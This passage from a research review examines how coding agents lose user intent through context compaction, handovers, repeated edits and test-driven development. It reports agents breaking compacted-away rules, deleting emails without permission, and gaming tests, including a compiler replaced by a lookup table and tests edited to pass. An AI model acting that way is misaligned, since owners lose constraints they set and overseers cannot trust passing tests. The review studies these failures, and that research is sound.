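StateForge, the researchers' remedy, keeps a list of the requirements that currently apply. After each message, a model updates the list, deleting requirements the user has replaced or withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on those requirements. StateForge inserts the list just before the user's latest message, and a separate check enforces the output format. The score rose from 0.367 to 0.467. It is less clear that the list caused the improvement, because in a separate comparison, simple recaps with the same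 number of model calls and the same amount of text did not score detectably worse.

Replacing the model's own list with a correct one gave a score of 0.549, still far below the 0.778 for the same task in a single message. So more than half of the loss remained even though the agent had every current requirement. The old conversation was also still there, and it seems to have kept interfering. This is a reason for an owner who has changed several requirements to write down the current ones and start a new session, rather than add another correction to the old session. However, in a separate test where agents handled deliveries and bookings for a simulated customer, the measured loss disappeared when the customer restated the complete final request at the end.

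### What compaction leaves out

When a long session fills the context window, the agent's software replaces the earlier part of the session with something shorter, a process called *compaction*. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI do this by default with a summary written by a model, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). The model has to write the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need next. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats this as a game in which the compaction method determines what is kept, and then an opponent, representing the agent's future needs, requests information.

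A typical summary records the goal, the state of the work and the next steps. A rule such as "never email anyone outside the company" is none of these, and it may not have come up for hours. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens to such rules. Agents received a rule, did a long stretch of unrelated work and then got a request they could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Across seven models and nine tasks, no agent broke the rule while the full history was in view. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of sessions, and for two of the models in 59%. Agents that had never received a rule did the forbidden thing in 47% of sessions.

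Violations occurred only in sessions where the summary had lost the rule. They appeared in 38% of those 315 sessions, compared with none of the 90 where the rule survived. Some of these sessions also contained text planted to push the rule out. To test whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the rule was missing and in none when Chen put it back. The violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

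Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a required reporting channel. These rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety rules such as not deleting a production database. Models learn in training to be careful with databases, so they often refuse to delete one even when the summary omits the rule. But the bank's approval threshold isn't in their training, so they can't reconstruct it if the summary leaves it out.

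Short summaries and repeated compaction made the problem worse. As Chen cut the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. After four rounds of compaction, the violation rate reached 78%. These were short, artificial sessions with deliberately tight summaries, so the results may overstate the problem in everyday use. Repeated compaction does harm because each round is another chance to drop a rule, and a later summary can't restore it if its writer sees only the earlier one.

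The same thing happens to ordinary instructions from users. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not delete any until the user said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, prompted only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One likely reason is that some summaries described the task as deleting emails rather than suggesting deletions, so the repeated instruction contradicted the summary.

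In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long conversations and research sessions, and on average only 17% survived compaction. That average includes two mechanical methods that preserved none. The conversations were also partly assembled from unrelated ones, which may have made the constraints look less relevant. But survival was also low in real coding sessions, where the best method preserved 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written into reports of software problems. Longer sessions lost more because the summaries stayed about the same length however much they covered.

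Both studies repair the loss by keeping constraints separate from the summary. Chen's *Constraint Pinning* copies each rule word for word into a protected list and adds the list to the context after every compaction. This brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues had a model extract the constraints and append them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them in the constructed sessions. Both methods need a constraint that someone has put into words, so they would miss the bank staff's dislike of automatic refunds if the staff had shown it only through their corrections.

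Some coding agents already keep more than a summary. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines the source code of eleven systems. One of them, Mistral Vibe, puts the user's earlier messages back into the context after compaction. Another, Hermes, closes the session and starts a new one linked to it, so the full history remains searchable. But an agent will search that history for missing information only if it detects that something is missing. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, chose when to compact. Depending on the model, they reopened the archived material after only 3.5 to 18.6% of compactions, although the true figures may be somewhat higher.

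### Handing over to another agent

An agent that takes over unfinished work starts with the files and whatever the previous agent wrote down. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points during 75 repair tasks and had a second agent continue. The second agent received the original task and the half-finished code, and in some runs also a full log of the earlier work or a set of notes. With a log or notes, it needed 20 to 59% fewer steps than with only the task and code, because it didn't have to rediscover what the first agent had tried and why it had changed each file.

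Agents given notes or the full log didn't always succeed more often. When Qwen took over from another copy of itself, it solved 46% of the tasks with the code alone, 51% with notes and 53% with the full log. The difference between code and notes could be due to chance, though notes brought a clear gain of about ten percentage points for a weaker model, Devstral. The original request was always available and official tests decided whether a task was solved, so these results would not show whether a handover had lost an unstated purpose.

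A note can also mention a requirement but make it seem optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The note to the next agent describes the approval as a formality that can follow later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the document anyway. Searching the note for the word "approval" would not have revealed the change, because the note still mentions it.

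After several rounds of summarising, 97% of notes no longer presented the original requirement as a condition for acting, and 32% of the agents that received them chose a forbidden action. Such failures would be less likely in practice, because the researchers designed the handovers to put pressure on the requirement and told the receiving agents to trust the note and not let a mere caveat stop them. The effects of repairing the notes are more informative than these rates. In one set of damaged notes, 85% led to a forbidden action, but none did after the researchers restored the full statement (the instruction to stop, what was missing, who could approve it and what to do meanwhile). In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop also reduced forbidden actions to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73%.

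Sun and colleagues also tried leaving the damaged notes uncorrected and telling the receiving agent to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to under 2%, but 95% of the notes still misrepresented the requirement. Anyone who looked only at the agent's actions would have missed this, and a later agent without the same instruction would have received the damaged note.

Handovers lose more when each note is a summary of the last one. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this with small text-based puzzles whose rules the agents had to discover. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one round each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough space for a person who knew the rules to state them all. Yet for all six models, including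 GPT-6 Astra, the chain finished only as good as the single agent had been after two and a half to four rounds.

To find the cause, Liu changed one thing at a time on the ten puzzles where each model lost the most. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 out of 5 in the chain and 4.24 as a single agent. When each new agent received the full record of all earlier rounds instead of a note, it scored 4.29, so changing agents did not lower the score. When agents still received a 300-character note, but its writer could consult the full record, the score was 3.47. About 70% of the loss therefore came from writing each note from only the previous note and a single round. The figure was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for a weaker model.

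When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so in 89% of cases, but the next note supplied a missing rule in only 14%. An agent can find some rules only by comparing several rounds, and by then the observations from the earlier rounds are gone. Telling the note writers to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, excluded and still open made no real difference. Longer notes helped, probably because they had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

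The puzzles are artificial, and Liu does not expect the loss to be the same size in real software. But people often reveal unstated intent in a similar way. A bank employee may reject an automatic refund on Monday, ask for a second confirmation on Wednesday and complain about a missing name in the log on Friday. An agent could infer from all three messages that the bank wants a person to be accountable for every payment, but it could not infer this from a note such as "added confirmation, fixed log". If the original messages are gone, later agents could not work it out either.

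## Repeated changes to code whose purpose is no longer known

A handover note omits some of the reasons behind the code, but many changes start without any note. Months after the original work, somebody asks for a small change, and a new agent opens the project with only the request, the code and the tests. The agent has to assume that any existing behavior the request doesn't mention is intended.

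Code whose purpose is no longer known is an unreliable specification. It includes behaviour that nobody intended, which a careful agent will preserve in case somebody relies on it. It also omits the reasons for its safeguards, so an agent trying to simplify the code may remove a safeguard that matters only in rare circumstances because it looks unnecessary. Since unintended behaviour and a safeguard can look exactly alike, a more cautious agent is more likely to keep accidents, while a bolder one is more likely to remove safeguards.

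### An invented example: three edits to a retry limit

Suppose an online shop charges cards through a payment provider that blocks any shop making more than 200 calls a minute. About 50 customers pay each minute, so the programmer made the program try each payment at most three times, 20 seconds apart. Even if the provider goes down, the program makes at most 150 calls a minute. The programmer left no comment explaining this. By accident, the program also retries a payment after a bank has declined the card, which is pointless.

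The shop first asks an agent to remove duplicated code. Payments, confirmation emails and stock updates each have their own retry loop with the same numbers, so the agent replaces all three loops with one shared function. It preserves the behaviour exactly, including the pointless retries after a declined card, and writes a test for those retries. But nothing now connects the number three in the shared function with payments.

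Later, some confirmation emails get lost when the mail server is busy, so a second agent raises the shared limit from three attempts to ten. The emails now arrive, but each payment also gets ten attempts. The 20-second wait still allows only three in any minute.

Then customers complain that the checkout hangs after a failed attempt. A third agent finds the wait, sees no reason for it and shortens it to one second. All the tests pass. The next time the provider goes down for a minute, the program makes more than 400 calls, and the provider blocks the shop.

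Each agent did what the shop asked, and a reviewer comparing any one diff with its request would probably have approved it. As a result, the code no longer has the safeguard, and a test now checks for the accidental behavior. Undoing the third edit would help only in short outages, because ten attempts per payment would still exceed the limit in a longer one. A comment about the provider's rule might have prevented this if the first agent had copied it into the shared function.

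### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a similar position. In the latest version of the benchmark, agents build 36 programs over a total of 196 stages, called "checkpoints". One program searches source code, first in Python only, then in other languages and with more elaborate patterns. At each checkpoint, the agent gets the files it has produced so far and a description of the new features, but not the earlier conversation. Unless it left notes among the files, it can learn the earlier requirements only from its own code.

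None of the 15 models completed a single program. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the checkpoints, or 28.1% when tests from earlier checkpoints were excluded. So in nearly half of the cases where the new features fully worked, the program failed to meet some earlier requirement, though it may never have met it. The tests are demanding and hidden from the agent. On the tests of core features alone, GPT-5.5 passed 67% of checkpoints.

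Orlanski and colleagues also measured two kinds of decline in the code. *Structural erosion* is the concentration of complexity in a few functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), a count of the independent paths through a function, which grows with every branch. Each function *f* gets a mass:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is ten functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each, their masses also add up to 200, so the erosion is 0.5. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

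For comparison, the researchers took the same measurements in 473 Python projects, using up to 30 commits (saved changes) from the history of each:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Histories in which erosion rises | 77% | 53% |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

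The growth rates are hard to compare because an agent's step is a whole set of new features, while a repository's step is the interval between two sampled commits. The levels are easier to compare, although the agents' programs are new and most of the repositories have a long history. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its CC rose from 13 to 92. Along the way, the model replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with a handwritten loop that handles seven options in nearly identical pairs of branches.

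Better prompts improved the agents' initial code, but the code generally still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate. Only GPT-5.4, with a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, finished with better code than it started with. The same prompt lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but GPT-5.5 also passed fewer checkpoints, 9.2% instead of 14.8%.

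Structural erosion is both a cause and a sign of lost intent, but either can occur without the other. Erosion causes the loss when an agent edits a 240-line function and misses what one of its branches protects, which can easily happen. It is also a sign, since a programmer with what Naur called the theory of the program would more often extend the existing structure than add another branch. But a badly eroded program may still do everything its owner wants, and the shop's code was tidier after the first edit, when the purpose of the limit began to disappear. In SlopCodeBench, erosion hardly predicted the pass rate at the next checkpoint (a correlation of −0.02), and the number of lines predicted it somewhat better (−0.21).

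### Agents that maintain other people's code

In SlopCodeBench, the agents extended code they had written themselves. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents old versions of 68 real Python projects. In each of 100 tasks, the agents had to bring a project up to a version that its developers had reached, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later. One agent looked at the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements. A second agent then changed the code, and the two repeated this for up to 20 rounds.

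Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two Claude Opus models completed more than half. Within each company, newer models consistently did better, and the gains were largest among those released in 2026. The agent that changed the code was not allowed to run any tests. In ordinary work it would run them and repair much of the damage. The result is therefore best read as a measure of how well a model can tell from the code what an edit will break, since the model has only the code to rely on when no test covers its purpose.

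Code from 15 of the 20 models scored higher than the human developers' code on surface conventions such as line length and naming, but code from all 20 scored lower on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers did. Chen and colleagues think the developers used the additional lines to improve the structure, though some of those lines may have served purposes that the tests don't cover.

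### Requests to "improve" the code

An agent asked for a particular feature knows part of what the owner wants. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) studied what happens without even that information. Four models, now old, solved 50 data-processing tasks and then revised their code 11 times. Each time, the model could no longer see the task, only its last version of the code and an instruction, which in some runs was just "improve it" or "make it better".

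The stronger models did best on the first turn, when up to 90% of their solutions were correct, but that share often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Under the vague instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's code grew more than fortyfold. More specific instructions, such as to make the code faster, changed its style but didn't keep it correct.

Part of the collapse probably occurs because the revised code no longer has the form the tests require. Tests of this kind typically expect the code to fit into a given program, for instance by storing its result under a certain name. The first version uses the right name, but nothing in the code marks it as required, so a model that reorganises everything may change it. Revision can also help. In the same study, Claude's accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 32% to 45% over the 12 turns. One possible reason for the difference is that a written solution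 usually makes clear which problem it solves, while code often doesn't.

### Changes that nobody requested

Models often change more code than they need to, even when asked only to fix a bug. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. To fix one single-line fault, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly input checks and conversions that no test required. Among 530 successful but very large repairs, 64% added defensive checks and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects.

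When the researchers added an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible, repairs exceeded the smallest repair by an average of 0.131 of the function's length, down from 0.195, and slightly more repairs succeeded. This instruction would protect the shop's retry limit during an unrelated repair, but it would equally protect the pointless retries.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 7,660 successful changes to whole projects by 18 recent models. They undid each block of changed code separately and reran the tests. In a set of real bug reports, an average of 11% of the blocks in a change could each be undone with the tests still passing. Of these blocks, 89% of those examined changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error. A later agent may mistake this behaviour for a requirement.

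Human developers' changes to the same projects did no better, with about 14% of blocks unneeded by the same test. On a stricter measure, which also counted a block as needed if it reproduced behaviour in the developers' version, the agents' share of unneeded blocks was 4.5 percentage points higher than the developers'. The agents changed 2.3 times as many lines, but the additional lines were mostly tests and documentation. Unneeded code therefore makes up roughly the same share of agents' changes as of people's, but agents add it faster.

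The same study shows that tests do little to protect a safeguard. Of the code blocks that human developers wrote for these repairs, 33% could be removed without making the tests fail, but only 3% were unneeded by the stricter measure. Goel and colleagues also automatically removed blocks from the agents' changes whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without them. Fewer than half of the removed blocks were unneeded, and 11% of the changes no longer solved the task. Most of the wrongly removed code handled situations that neither set of tests covered, as the shop's limit did.

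### How well people understand code they approved

This would matter less if the person who approved the code could still explain it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and developers to write one small Java method themselves, produce another with a chat model, and only read the description of a third. They then planted errors in all three methods and asked participants to find them.

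| Code | Errors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People who worked with the model therefore understood the code better than a stranger would, but less well than if they had written it themselves. The difference is modest, as expected for a single method that participants had finished shortly before. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. An earlier experiment with 21 people, which Oertel and colleagues cite, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

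The gap appears to be larger with agents, which do more of the work on their own. For *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. When asked to recognise their own code, the agent users scored 59% and the chatbot users 96%. On questions about the purpose of parts of the code, the scores were 63% and 86%. The second result matters more here because a person who doesn't know why a piece of code exists can't explain its purpose to the next agent.

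Many users of coding agents don't read enough of the generated code to know whether it follows their specification. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) studied 33 students. The median student read 30% of the generated code before saving it to the project, and only 48% of students agreed that they had noticed when the agent departed from the specification. The students assessed themselves and were working to a deadline, so professionals may well do better.

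### A company where output doubled and reverts did not

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI was undoing many of its code changes. Frequent reversals might be expected if agents were regularly destroying the purpose of existing code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review, from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

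The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository. This is good evidence against a sudden wave of changes bad enough to withdraw, and He and colleagues interpret it that way. It also counts against the claim that AI-written changes usually do obvious damage.

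But a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to one change and finds it easier to undo that change than to repair the code. The shop's program would fail only at the next outage, perhaps months after the third edit, and the shop would probably fix it with a new change. The statistics would then include one more bug fix and no revert. At the company, bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8 times, in the researchers' estimates), but it isn't clear from the data whether the faults were old or new. The revert share also fell while the number of reverts rose, because the total grew faster. Much of the AI-written code was less than half a year old when the study ended.

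Human review also became less common. Over the study period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. An automated reviewer can find many faults, but it has no more access than the agent to a reason that nobody wrote down.

Other organisations show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, their human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without detectable AI use. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in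 popular public repositories, although somebody may have looked at them without commenting.

The company's gains also depended on the age of the code. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The difference may be partly because old code contains more decisions that nobody remembers. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

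Some of the harm may be rework, which revert counts also don't include. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found that after software projects adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, new code needed more rework to meet the projects' standards. The most experienced developers, who are also the most likely to remember why the older code is the way it is, reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less original code.

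## Passing the tests while missing the purpose

A test covers only a few of the cases the owner wants the software to handle. Programmers accept this because when someone writes a program to serve a purpose and it handles the tested cases correctly, it usually handles similar cases correctly too. Passing the tests is weaker evidence when a coding agent keeps editing the code and rerunning the tests until they all pass, because the agent stops at the first version that passes, regardless of how it handles other cases. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

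Suppose the bank tests its approval rule by having a clerk try to reverse a $300 fee without a supervisor, and the program must refuse. An agent can add the check to the button that the test presses but leave it out of a new page for reversing fees in bulk. If the agent writes the test and wrongly believes the limit is $1,000, it will use $1,000 in both the code and the test. If a later change removes the check, the agent can edit the failing test so that it passes when the reversal goes through. In each case, all the tests pass, and clerks can reverse fees that the bank wanted a supervisor to approve.

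### Programs that pass only the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests overstate success in realistic use. In each of 30 tasks, an agent builds a complete program from a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering a single feature. The programs range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent never sees the held-out tests, an average of 93 per task, most of which combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features this way.

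The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

| Program | Visible | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| C compiler, final version | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| C compiler, earlier version from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

The database had separate code for each feature, and these pieces didn't share information. The grouping code, for instance, couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The final C compiler looked up stored answers instead of compiling anything. The agent, Codex, had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the software directing the run kept whichever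 version scored highest on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

A small gap is not enough to show that a program is good, since one that fails every test has a gap of zero.

The abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives the figure as 27 and applies it to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. This adds up to about 50 points between the smallest task and the largest. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, size explains only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

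All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguished them. Stronger models did better on the held-out tests, but every model still scored lower on them than on the visible tests. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap averaged 43 to 48 points across three procedures for choosing which version to develop further. More rounds of revision didn't reliably help. Newer models probably have smaller gaps, given the trend among the models in the study.

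### Gaming or failure to generalise

Zhao and colleagues call the gap *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving the goal it stands for, and they interpret any positive gap as a sign of gaming. But their evidence mostly suggests more ordinary failures. When they inspected the programs, deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. Much more often, features worked alone but not together, or a program mishandled unusual cases. They also say that the database agent was not deliberately gaming the tests.

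Some gap would appear even if models didn't game the tests, because it is harder to make features work in combination. If each feature works in 95% of situations, independently of the others, a test of one feature passes 95% of the time and a test of four passes 81% (0.95⁴), a gap of 14 points. Weaker models' larger gaps also fit this explanation, since it takes skill to design a structure that all the features can share.

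The researchers also showed the agents tests of combinations. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but that task had only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. If the agents had mainly been exploiting the absence of such tests, adding them should have helped more consistently.

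The compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision failed for another reason. SpecBench's visible tests played no part in its development, so nobody could have gamed them. Its tests during development were a standard collection of over 900 C programs, which check only that correct programs produce correct output. The compiler passes them all, but it also accepts many incorrect programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. C programmers rely on the compiler to report such mistakes.

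The owner gets a program unfit for its purpose in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. Anyone who reads the code will recognise a lookup table. Better tests can help an agent that didn't know which combinations mattered, but may not help one that can't build them.

An appendix contains an earlier study in which agents sped up 43 small routines for graphics processors. The share of routines that became faster in isolation exceeded the share that also sped up the training of a full AI model by 26 percentage points after 10 rounds of optimisation, and by 58 after 100. Some of this gap may be harmless, since a faster routine has little effect on a program that spends little time running it. Prompting agents to review their own work for exploits reduced the problem in some set-ups, but on a second benchmark, one version of this prompt increased how often agents appeared to succeed without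 really doing so, from 44% to 65%.

### Training a model on the check

In SpecBench, the check affected one program at a time, but training a model on a check can affect everything the model later writes. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied this with planning tasks in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*. A model translates an instruction into a formal planning problem, and a program called a solver searches for actions that reach the goal. The solver receives only the formal problem. If the instruction asks for a red block on a blue block on a green one, but the formal goal includes only red on blue, the solver can find a valid plan that never puts the blue block on the green one.

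Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with solver success as the only reward. They counted a formal problem as faithful if the solver could solve it and it matched the original task.

| Method | Solvable | Faithful | Unfaithful share of solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without this training | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without this training | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
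| Qwen2.5-7B trained on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the researchers' method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

The last column is the difference between the first two divided by the first, so (39.8 − 25.6) ÷ 39.8 gives 35.7%. Training on solver success produced more solvable problems but slightly fewer faithful ones. The drop in faithful problems is small enough to be chance, but the rise in the unfaithful share is clearer. The most common change was a weakened goal, found in 38% of the unfaithful problems. Others had altered rules for the actions, the wrong types of object or missing constraints. The effect varied by task. Compared with GPT-4o, the proportion of results that were faithful fell from 75% to 51% on a block-stacking task but rose from 0% to 20% on another.

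The researchers' method uses the same model in two further roles: a judge that predicts whether the solver will succeed, and an editor that repairs failures using the solver's error messages. Without the judge, the unfaithful share was 33%. The size of the judge's benefit is surprising because it learns only from the solver's results, never from human judgments of meaning. Zhang and colleagues prove that the judge's score tracks correctness as long as solver success and correctness rarely disagree. But training on solver success alone failed because the two often disagreed, so the proof's assumption excludes most of the problem.

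### One misunderstanding in both code and tests

An agent that misunderstands a request will probably make the same mistake in its tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much it matters whether the code or the tests are written first. From five models' faulty solutions to short programming tasks, they selected those with the least obvious faults. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone found 25% of these faults. Tests written after the faulty code found 14%, and asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

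When a model writes tests that check for what the code does instead of what the description requires, the likely reason is that the code is in its context window as it works out the expected results. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) gives an example from Java, which has two ways of storing text. The usual comparison treats two identical texts as different if the program stores them in different ways. A model that sees code with this fault may record "different" as the correct answer.

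Coding agents usually write tests late. Goel and colleagues examined 5,439 changes in which agents had edited tests. In 52% of them, every surviving test edit came after the last necessary code edit, and in 31% the agent made them in the same step as that edit. Only 17% had any surviving test edit made before that code edit.

Agents' tests are also a poor guide to whether a larger system follows its design. In the experiments where agents built research software over about 60 requests, Yan and colleagues found a low correlation between the pass rate of the agents' tests and IF50, the overall score for faithfulness to the design. (They plot the relationship but give no coefficient in the text.) They suggest that the tests confirm whatever the agent built. For example, an agent that has dropped the coordinate update from its model has no reason to test for it. But half of IF50 measures whether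 the program reuses its own modules, and tests of behaviour wouldn't detect that even if whoever wrote them knew the design perfectly.

Other tests pass whether or not the code does what it should. In one task from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming email. Its test checked that the function returned zero when there was nothing new to process. The test still passed when the benchmark replaced the function with one that only returned zero. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that, in most of the fixes that projects accepted, the added tests also passed on the old, slow version. A simple precaution is to check whether a new test fails on the code from before the change.

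*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) found weak or no explicit checks of the result in 80% of 86,156 changes that agents had made to test files. In a comparison of Java projects, however, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) found that tests added with an agent's help were more likely to include an explicit check than tests written without an agent, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that agents write worse tests than people.

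Agents seem to rely more than other developers on *mocks*, stand-ins for real components such as a payment provider. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' test changes added mocks, compared with 26% of other developers'. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but they imitate only the behavior their author knows about. If an agent doesn't know that the online shop's payment provider blocks frequent callers, its mock provider won't block anyone, and the code with the shortened wait between payment attempts will pass its tests.

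### Tests changed to match the code

An agent with a failing test can change the code or the test. Changing the test is right if the owner has changed the requirement, but wrong if the new code broke something the owner still wants. The edited test may look the same in both cases.

Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 accepted pull requests that showed signs of agent involvement to 95,759 that didn't, all from 391 Java projects. Among changes of similar size in the same project, those with signs of agent involvement had 24 to 30% lower odds of modifying existing tests and 23 to 49% lower odds of deleting them. When they modified a test, they were more likely to add a check. This is evidence against the idea that agents routinely remove inconvenient tests, at least in changes that a project accepts. But the counts don't show whether a particular edit made a test weaker.

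Leaving tests unchanged can also be a mistake. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents worked from error messages, which outdated tests don't produce when they pass.

### Maintainers' judgements of patches that pass

A project's maintainers can judge whether a change serves purposes that the project's tests don't cover. For its study *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches for real reported faults. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

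Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. Adjusted for that baseline, they would have accepted about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the share is between a third and a half.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the reported problem, and others because they broke code elsewhere in the project. They rejected many more because the code, though it worked, was wordy or ignored the project's standards. Such a patch may still serve the purpose of the fix, although a project's standards are often part of what its owners want but didn't write in the fault report. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality.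 Newer models may do better. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's objections.

AI models can break maintainers' requirements even when those requirements are stated. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 303 repair tasks in *SWE-Gate* around requirements from real code reviews, with one set of tests for each repair and another for the requirement. In one of the original reviews, a contributor to Pydantic, a library for checking data, had added a useful option in a way that would have broken other people's programs. The reviewer suggested a way to add it that left the existing interface intact. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these (34%) broke the stated requirement. This rate is probably higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers chose cases where a natural repair would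 break the requirement.

### What held-out tests, independent authors and protected files fix

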